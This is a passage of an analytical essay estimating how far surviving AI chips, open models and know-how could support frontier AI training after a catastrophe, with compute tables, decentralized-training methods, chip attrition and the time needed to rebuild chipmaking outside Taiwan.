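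Survivors would also have time to use engineers' skills before those skills were lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that nuclear weapons skills might vanish after two generations without weapons work. The knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads, was lost in only about a decade, but the surviving accelerators would wear out over a similar period, so the skills would not be needed for much longer than that. Few AI engineers would retire in that time. The bigger danger is that they would die in the catastrophe or be needed for other work.

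Even so, running old code on different hardware takes skill. Marin had developed its software on Google's TPUs and had to adapt it to Nvidia's chips. Dial describes a fault on the Nvidia chips that appeared in about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps. An error in a calculation split across several chips made part of the model's output layer collapse. In another case, training looked fine until someone raised one learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, by 20 percent. The largest spike in adjustment size then rose from about 6 to about 60 times the median.

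The team found such problems by using the machines as much as possible in the month before the launch and looking through many graphs by hand. Dial was deliberately looking for surprises, a habit that is easier to learn from a colleague than from a manual. Survivors who had to combine several kinds of salvaged chips would probably run into more such problems than Marin did.

An earlier Marin run shows how inexperience can make training harder. Most days, one person kept the 32-billion-weight model running, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Partway through, the loss began to jump, and Hall recalls that finishing took "much surgery" and a move to more stable hardware. Marin then published a retrospective explaining the instability and the fix, so other teams can learn about the problem without having to discover it themselves. Other teams share such lessons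 in talks. AI Council's *Trinity* advertises a talk about a model with 400 billion weights, which covers what broke when the team first tried Muon at scale and how the team recovered from GPU faults.

The uninvention argument is strongest for the largest training runs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 18 minutes. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of Marin's size would have one about every 39 hours. Hall says that Marin's system recovers from hardware failures automatically, but that isn't much evidence that the same team could manage a cluster that fails 80 times a day. Few organisations have run jobs that large, and their public papers explain only part of how they did it. Survivors might not need this skill at first, since their chips would probably be scattered, but they would need it once they gathered enough chips for frontier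 training.

### Models that can do some of the work

MacKenzie's chapter, written in the 1990s, describes tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Today's models have partly overcome that obstacle. A model's ability to find software bugs is stored in weights that nobody can read as a set of instructions, but anyone with the file can copy that ability exactly, which was never possible with a retired bomb designer's skills.

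A surviving model could explain a paper to a beginner, write code to carry out the method and search long logs for the cause of a crash. It would also have learned from the forum posts and bug reports in its training data, which contain practical details that papers leave out. It would have less information about methods that labs had kept secret, and none about work done after its training, unless someone gave it the documents.

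AI companies already rely heavily on this kind of help. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code added at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a company securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

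These figures don't mean that a few survivors with a model could replace a lab. Anthropic's engineers direct and review Claude's work, and they have the company's private code, records of past experiments and large clusters for testing new ideas. Even if a model writes nine tenths of the code, a team without experienced reviewers may lack the most important tenth. The 26 percent figure also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers work done under human supervision.

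Survivors might also have to use a weaker model. With a lag of three to ten months, the best open model of December 2026 roughly matches the best public closed models from some point between February and September. Over nearly the same period, the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter. An open model might therefore be able to lead from under 1 percent to about a quarter of such work, assuming it had Anthropic's tools and staff.

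Marin's success with ten people is also inconclusive. Feuer's post links to a comparison of Marin's models on Anthropic's Claude service, so the team seems to have had some help from a closed model.

Models would probably help most with faults that show up quickly, because they can propose a fix, test it and try again. They would be less dependable with intermittent faults like the one that appeared in one run in ten, where a wrong diagnosis could waste weeks of irreplaceable chip time. A few experienced engineers could use a model to do the work of a much larger team, but beginners would find it hard to tell when its advice was wrong.

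Researchers could directly test, at fairly low cost, whether published knowledge is enough to train a useful model. They could give ten engineers an open model, an archive of papers and code, and a few hundred accelerators, but no internet connection, and measure how long they take to train one. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

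## How much frontier work could the surviving stock support?

Survivors who had the weights, the software and the know-how would still be limited by their computing power. Running an old model takes a few servers at most, but the research behind a new frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of chips. Their progress would also depend on whether scattered chips can work together and how quickly researchers find methods that need fewer operations.

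### Running and adapting old models

Almost any holder could run existing models. Kimi K3 needs 24 H100s in practice, and many smaller open models need only one. The largest closed models would take more. A commenter on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion weights, which at 4.25 bits each would fill the memory of 67 H100s.

A shortage of chips would also reduce what each model could achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually has to cap the computing an AI agent can use in a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents can solve harder tasks when the cap is raised. A town with one server would therefore get less out of the same weights than a company with thousands, although it could make up some of the difference by letting the model work for longer.

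Adapting a model takes more arithmetic. An H100 can do just under 10^15 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate. Meta achieved about 40 percent of that when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a realistic figure for a well-run cluster. Suppose a holder wants to train a model with 32 billion weights on another billion tokens, the equivalent of about 7,500 long books. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, a server with eight H100s would need:

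6 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ (8 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 60,000 seconds, or 17 hours

Memory is a tighter limit than time. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must store the weights, the latest adjustments and running averages of earlier ones. Training the 32-billion-weight model this way would take up 512 of the server's 640 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would need 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s. Most holders would probably use methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model.

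### How long a new frontier model would take

For the third level, training a new model as strong as the best before the catastrophe, a useful reference point comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed how well successive Claude models had learned to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

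10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. The table shows how long this run and three others would take on clusters of different sizes, assuming every chip is an H100 and none fails.

| Training run | FLOP | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's 535-billion-weight model | 2.5 × 10^24 | 72 days | 7 days | 17 hours | 4 hours |
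| Largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 years | 110 days | 11 days | 3 days |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 7 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days | 36 days |

Epoch AI estimated the Grok 4 figure and calls that training run the largest known. Larger ones may exist, because most developers no longer publish such figures.

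One percent of a stock of 40 million H100e, or 400,000, could match the training compute of most 2026 Claude models in about a week if it were in one cluster. Even the 240,000 H100e in the most pessimistic nuclear-war case would need 12 days, or two months for a run the size of Grok 4's.

Training the strongest Claude models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification that this figure includes post-training. Forum member Vladimir Nesov replies that the figure covers only "most" of the models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since then would allow an equally strong model for about 10^26. The low figure is bad news to backslashN because it would make secret training harder to prevent, but needing less compute would also help survivors resume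 AI development.

The times in the table could be wrong by a factor of two or three. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Chinese companies get 15 to 35 percent of the peak rate from the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. At 15 percent, every run would take 2.7 times as long. But training with 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for V3, could cut the times by up to half.

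Small clusters would also wear out during a long run. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, a cluster that started with 1,000 would need more than 14 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with 8 if none failed. It could never finish a run the size of Grok 4's. That would require at least 3,700 chips at the start, and with so few the run would take decades.

### Research takes more chips than the final run

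The final run, which produces the released model, is only the last step. Before it, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training text and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final runs with all spending on research and development compute at three companies:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
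| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies pay for compute mostly by the chip-hour, so these shares can be applied to chip-days. If the final run is a tenth of the total, a new model of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 million chip-days instead of 2.9 million. That would take 290 days on 100,000 chips, or four months on all 240,000 H100e in the worst nuclear-war case. It would take eight years on 10,000 chips, so the holder of a cluster that size would do better to copy other people's results and skip most of the experiments.

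Survivors might be able to do that, because they would already know a lot about what works. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax fits the prediction, though its share would fall to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models. Z.ai does not fit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also concludes that companies behind the frontier still bear the cost of experiments, despite copying the leaders.

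These companies were trying to keep up with rivals that hid their methods. Survivors could rerun a published recipe such as Marin's with few experiments, but the further they tried to go beyond it, the closer the number of experiments they needed would come to a normal lab's.

Another way to judge the surviving stock is to compare it with a leading lab's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers.

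The 240,000 H100e in the worst nuclear-war case is therefore comparable to what OpenAI had during 2024, the year it released o1. If one organisation controlled all those chips, it could do frontier research at that scale. If only the chips in the United States and China stopped running, the remaining 3.6 million H100e would be enough for two labs the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025. The 31 million in the chip-supply case would be enough for about 18. In practice there would be fewer labs, because most of the chips would be used for other work.

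### Training across scattered sites

All these figures assume that the chips can work as one machine. In ordinary training, each chip works on a different piece of text, and all of them must combine their adjustments before the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, with each of the 235,000 steps taking eight days.

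A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it for up to 500 steps before exchanging anything. The sites then share the changes to their weights, combine them into one update and continue training from the updated model. Sending the changes as 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts the traffic by another factor of eight.

With such methods, the connections between surviving data centres could be good enough. For a model with a trillion weights, an update at 4 bits per weight is half a terabyte. Sending it would take seven minutes over a 10-gigabit fibre link, but more than 18 hours at the 60 megabits per second of a typical home upload.

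By 2026, several groups had trained models on computers connected over the ordinary internet. The FLOP figures below assume six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Fraction of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/3,900 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1 trillion | 4.3 × 10^23 | 1/230 |

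*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these and reports scores competitive with those of Llama 2 70B and another model trained on a conventional cluster. The paper acknowledges that the models differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the slow links reduced performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method used in the run, reports scores of 56 to 82 percent for the internet-trained model on four standard tests, compared with 33 to 72 percent for INTELLECT-1. Much of that improvement probably comes from the model's larger size.

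Experiments that changed only the number of sites give better evidence of how much compute DiLoCo loses. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the run would need 1.5 times as many operations to reach the same quality. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. By the same reasoning, 64 sites would need 2.25 times as many operations as one. The 240,000 chips of the worst nuclear-war case would then take 27 days instead of 12 to match a run of 10^26 FLOP. This loss is tolerable, but nobody has publicly tested the extrapolation at that scale.

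Gaming GPUs would add much less. *Agora* (2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B on 330 computers, most with consumer GPUs, by giving each one only part of the model. Volunteers joined and left throughout the 40-day run. About 19 H100s in a data centre could have done the same arithmetic in the same time.

Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible and doubts only that volunteers will ever supply enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. After a catastrophe, a government that had taken control of its country's data centres would not need volunteers, and it could use dedicated fibre where that survived. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run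 across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

### Mixed and unreliable chips

A salvaged cluster would probably contain several types of chip, and developers have little experience of training on such mixtures. In its study of how long chip designs stay in use at the frontier, Epoch AI found only four cases of developers training a single model on more than one design. Developers may have had no need to mix designs, since they could buy thousands of identical chips.

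Google DeepMind has since developed a method that suits mixed and ageing hardware. The method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), divides the chips into groups that never wait for each other. A central program collects updates once enough groups are ready, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A slow group contributes less without delaying the rest, and a group that breaks down can catch up later.

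The team simulated a cluster in which each chip failed once a year on average. The table shows how much of the cluster's time would go to useful work.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, everything stops at a failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that can shrink and continue | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 16 independent groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

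If age made chips fail four times as often, 150,000 old chips would have about as many failures a day as 600,000 new ones. Ordinary training on the old chips would be stopped most of the time, but dividing them into 16 independent groups would reduce the loss to a little of their time. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips, but they produced models that performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

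Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because most of the work is inference. Many machines can answer practice problems while a smaller cluster adjusts the weights. The machines answering problems can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't need fast links. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines answering problems did four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights.

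Survivors could gain a lot from reinforcement learning without training a new model from scratch. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text, scored 137. The tests used different settings for different models, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the way to surpass the old open models with the least compute may be to do more reinforcement learning on the best of them, and many separate sites could share that work.

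### Would progress continue without new chips?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In the chip-supply case, developers could sustain that growth for a while by giving a larger share of the stock to a single run. A tenth of 31 million H100e could do about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Starting from Grok 4's level, training runs growing at that rate would reach this size in less than two years. After that, most further progress would have to come from better methods.

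*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. It puts results from many tests on one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared, and then looks at how much compute models of equal ability needed at different times. If the fall continued at that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would take 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, about as much as Marin has already used with roughly 1,900 H100e.

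Some of this improvement may depend on having more chips every year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the rest gave less than another tenfold gain. Together, these gains come to under 100 times in eleven years, or at most 1.5 times a year.

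Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the rest to two changes that help more in larger runs. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other was a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text.

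This conclusion is disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, looked for gains of this kind in its data on published models and judged them negligible. Gundlach and colleagues used a stronger method, controlled experiments, but their largest model had only 29 million weights, so their results for large runs are extrapolations.

If the gains from better algorithms depend on the scale of training, survivors who could still do runs of 10^26 FLOP would keep the gains already made at that size but miss out on new methods that only help in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, progress on a fixed stock of chips would stop once developers had found the best algorithms their compute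 could exploit.

Anthropic's recent models are evidence against the extreme version. Some set records with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, a 2025 model, so methods must have improved a great deal without larger training runs. But Anthropic was adding research chips throughout, and it may have trained its smaller models partly on the outputs of larger ones. Survivors with a shrinking stock of chips would have less of both advantages.

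### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

Researchers find better methods by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need chips. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about whether more thinking can replace tests. The dispute is central because the answer also determines how far AI systems could speed up AI research without more hardware. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, the number of chips limits the pace however many researchers there are.

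Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour from 27 yearly records of spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they compared research compute directly with labour, the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers could easily replace chips. It fell to about zero when they assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of a frontier run, and in that case researchers could not replace chips at all.

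The data can't show which model is right. Lacking better information, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development in 2024 as on final training runs. The two studies may separate research from training differently, but a gap that large makes the estimates hard to trust.

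In the pessimistic model, the number of useful experiments depends on research compute divided by the size of a frontier training run. Labs needed more research chips every year because their models kept growing. Survivors could avoid this by keeping their models the same size, and a fixed stock of chips would then support the same number of experiments each year. With 9 percent annual attrition, the number of experiments would fall by 9 percent a year unless survivors trained smaller models.

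Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that a lack of chips would slow research much at first. Researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and look for improvements that need little computing. Smaller experiments would help survivors only if the results held at full scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of AI research, leaves the effect of scarce experimental compute to future work.

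Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that falls between Whitfill and Wu's two results:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed the formula's exponents. The evaluation organisation METR had attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once growth in research compute is counted. Under the formula, a lab that lost half its research chips would need 1.76 times as much labour to maintain its pace. A lab that lost 99 percent of them but kept all its staff would work at about an eighth of its former pace.

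AI models could do some of the research, but running them would use some of the same scarce chips. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, better methods also let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. A fixed stock of chips could then support a growing research staff, if the models were good enough to do the work.

### When better methods would outrun attrition

Suppose that methods improve by a factor *g* each year, and a fraction *a* of the chips fails. The effective capacity of the stock, meaning what it can achieve compared with the same chips and the methods of the first year, then changes by:

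yearly factor = *g* × (1 − *a*)

At 9 percent attrition, methods have to improve by about 10 percent a year for effective capacity to stay level. Sixfold progress would easily be enough, and so would the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues' results allow at small scale. At 25 percent attrition, the required improvement rises to 33 percent a year.

Past rates of progress came from an industry with all its people and chips, however. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of what would remain:

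new *g* = (old *g*)^*m*, where *m* = (share of researchers left)^0.55 × (share of research chips left)^0.45

The table shows the yearly factor after 9 percent attrition, for old rates of 6 and 2.5. The shares of surviving chips are illustrative. The 10 percent share is close to the case in which chips in the United States and China go offline, and the 1 percent share is close to the worst nuclear-war case.

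| Research chips left | Researchers left | Yearly factor if *g* was 6 | Yearly factor if *g* was 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 100% | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A value below 1 means the stock becomes less capable every year despite better methods. This happens only when nearly all the chips and most of the researchers are gone, but the third and fourth rows are close enough to 1 that a few bad years could push them below it. Losing researchers matters about as much as losing chips, and a war that knocked out the United States and China would remove a large part of both. AI models could do some of the missing researchers' work.

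The table is probably too optimistic about the long run. It treats the surviving research effort as constant, although attrition would shrink it too. Greenblatt's formula is also a simple model of today's labs, and nobody knows whether it holds after a hundredfold cut. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of recent AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger runs and more spending on data. With a fixed stock, most of the gains from larger runs would also end.

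Better methods would also change when it makes sense to start a long run. A short wait shortens the run by more than the time lost if the run would take longer than 1/ln *g* years, where *g* is the factor by which methods improve each year and ln is the natural logarithm. That threshold is under seven months for sixfold yearly progress and about two and a half years for 1.5-fold progress. The holder with 1,000 chips would need eight years to match a run of 10^26 FLOP if none of the chips failed. If others kept improving methods 1.5-fold each year, this holder could wait nearly three years before starting and still finish in a little more than five years, including the wait. In the meantime, the chips could run existing models or be stored unplugged in a dry room.

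## How long until newly made chips outweigh the surviving ones?

The calculations so far assume that nobody makes new accelerators. While the factories run, new chips quickly outweigh old ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that all the big designers had sold by the end of 2025. After a catastrophe, the surviving chips would keep their share of total computing power for as long as chipmaking stayed shut down. Estimates of the length of that shutdown range from under two years to about fifteen.

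### How an accelerator gets made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design the circuits with specialised software. The finished design is a set of files, which people can copy as easily as model weights. But each design fits one manufacturer's process, so moving it from TSMC to Intel or Samsung means redoing much of the layout and testing, which can easily take more than a year.

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of extremely pure silicon. According to Prewave, which sells supply-chain monitoring, a single mine in North Carolina supplies the quartz for almost every wafer in the world. Deloitte identifies specialty gases, gallium, germanium and antimony as other choke points. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials comes from China, which also has about 90 percent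 of the rare earths they need.

At the fab, lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch it, add material and clean the surface, layer after layer. Published step counts range from more than 1,000 to about 5,000. The industry names each process generation after a length, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number no longer measures anything in particular, but a smaller one means more transistors in the same area. The finished pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic are called logic dies, and none can be much larger than 850 square millimetres.

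A logic die is useless for large models without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. A packaging plant puts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of tiny copper connections. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS.

Since every accelerator needs all three parts, the scarcest one sets the output:

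accelerators per year = the smallest of (logic supply, memory supply, packaging capacity)

Rebuilding a fab therefore achieves little if nobody can package the chips.

### What each catastrophe would break

| Step | Where most of it is | Taiwan's fabs lost | Severe pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Continues | Slows down | Files may survive, designers may not |
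| Pure materials | Japan, China, United States | Mostly continue, but China may stop exports | Mines and ships lack crews | Several sources lost and trade cut |
| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, Germany | Continue | Engineers cannot travel to fabs | Lost if Europe is hit |
| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan | Mostly lost | Intact but short of staff | Mostly lost |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Mostly continues | Intact but short of staff | Lost if South Korea is hit |
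| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Nearly all lost | Intact but short of staff | Nearly all lost if Taiwan is hit |

A war over Taiwan could also disrupt the steps of chip production done elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics, whose scenarios appeared in Insurance Journal (2026), assumes that a war between the United States and China would disrupt ports in Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia and end China's chip exports. It estimates that production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75 percent, compared with 60 percent in a blockade alone. Even if South Korea's memory factories were intact, they could have trouble importing chemicals or exporting products. SK Hynix also relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks.

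A pandemic would leave every machine in place, but restarting them with fewer specialists would take time. The time a new fab needs to start production after installing its machines gives a rough upper estimate. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* puts the time to qualify production lines and raise output at up to a year, or longer for the most advanced chips. A fab that had shut down carefully would probably need less time, unless the disease had killed many of the people who knew its machines.

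After a nuclear war, the repair times could add up because some repairs would have to wait for others. A new fab needs lithography machines, and ASML can't build those without optics from Zeiss and thousands of other parts. In the chip-supply case, companies on several continents could rebuild different steps at once.

### What stands outside Taiwan at the end of 2026

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92 percent, and the American share in 2022 at zero. RAND gives the same 92 percent for TSMC's share of logic chips at 10 nm or smaller. Bloomberg Economics, using 2024 capacity, puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic at 62 percent. The estimates probably use different definitions of "cutting-edge", so the fall from 92 to 62 percent is not a reliable measure of how much capacity has moved.

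TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips, and its capacity is growing 1.8-fold in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Intel's newest fab, also in Arizona, can probably process around 40,000 wafers a month when fully running. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea.

TSMC expects to start 3 nm production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027. It will begin moving tools into its third Arizona fab in September 2027, Chen reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, expects 3 nm production in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. The latest phase in Arizona was due to break ground on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). TSMC has committed a total of $265 billion to the United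 States, James reports in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026).

Even so, Taiwan keeps the newest technology and most of the growth. TSMC's 2 nm fabs, all in Taiwan so far, should reach 90,000 to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. *台积电法说会*, 张's report on TSMC's October earnings call, says the company plans 13 more plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. TSMC's chief executive expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond once the plants there are complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

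AI needs fewer of these wafers than one might expect, though. Suppose the first Arizona fab can process 20,000 wafers a month, and each wafer yields 40 good dies of the largest size:

20,000 × 12 × 40 ≈ 9.6 million dies a year

Nvidia's B300 uses two such dies and counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the fab could supply the logic for 4.8 million B300s a year, or 12 million H100e. That is about half of Nvidia's estimated output in 2026. Both inputs are assumptions, and the fab would have to stop making everything else. Still, a government that prioritized AI over phones and laptops could get many logic dies from a single surviving fab.

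The memory supply is also fairly secure in this case, because most of it comes from South Korea. The supply chain breaks at packaging, because all 11 of TSMC's advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan. TrendForce cites a report that the first batch of Arizona chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD went to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans a packaging plant in Arizona. Intel already sells advanced packaging, but its manufacturing arm earned only $307 million from outside customers in 2025, including for packaging.

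Packaging capacity should be quicker to rebuild than a leading-edge fab, since an interposer is mostly wiring and doesn't need the finest lithography. TSMC bought an old LCD factory in Tainan in 2024 and expects to package more than 40,000 wafers a month there by late 2026. But TSMC has its own experts, and its suppliers are close by. As a rough guess, a company without these advantages might need twice as long, which is still years rather than decades.

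### From twenty months to fifteen years

The most pessimistic forecast, from 2022, is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry. Its reasons are that fabs and their tools take years to build, that Samsung and Intel also depend on Taiwanese inputs, and that engineers would need decades to regain the lost know-how. A much more optimistic estimate is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC.

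Critics of the 15-year figure answer that Arizona has gone from a building site to a working fab since 2022, and that governments have begun to deal with the shortage of rare-earth suppliers. The Arizona record only partly supports them. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and began 4 nm production in late 2024, so its first fab took more than four years. The second should go from installing tools to mass production in about a year. But TSMC has had its headquarters intact throughout, and TrendForce cites supply-chain sources who say it plans to send still more staff to the United States to speed up the work. After the loss of Taiwan, a rebuilding effort could copy the Arizona fab and train workers there, but it might not have the people who solved the fab's problems.

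TSMC builds faster at home, which shows how much those people and suppliers matter. It says another 3 nm fab in Tainan will begin mass production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the October earnings call. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, likewise expects countries already investing in chip production to recover best, provided that they overcome talent shortages and build complete supply chains.

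The 15-year forecast also covers chips of all kinds, and accelerators could recover sooner than the average. They need a modest share of leading-edge wafer capacity, as calculated above, and their buyers would outbid almost everyone else. In the chip-supply case, a few years of very low output followed by fast growth seems more likely than a 15-year slump, mainly because fabs, memory and lithography machines would all survive somewhere. After a nuclear war that also hit Europe and East Asia, recovery could take longer than 15 years.

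Money would also be tighter. TSMC has spent nearly $240 billion on capacity in ten years, and Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world 9.6 percent of its annual output in the first year. It estimates that China would lose 11 percent of GDP and the United States 6.6 percent. In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

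These measures of damage to whole economies are a poor guide to who could still make accelerators. In the Bloomberg war scenario, China's manufacturers face a 30 percent chip shortage, far milder than the shortage elsewhere, because China keeps its own production. China's economy still suffers more, partly because it also loses its trade with the United States.

### What older fabs could make

Fabs that lack the newest machines could fill part of the gap. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, but it makes Huawei's chips on a 7 nm-class process with older lithography. That process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's resulting Ascend 950 accelerator does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

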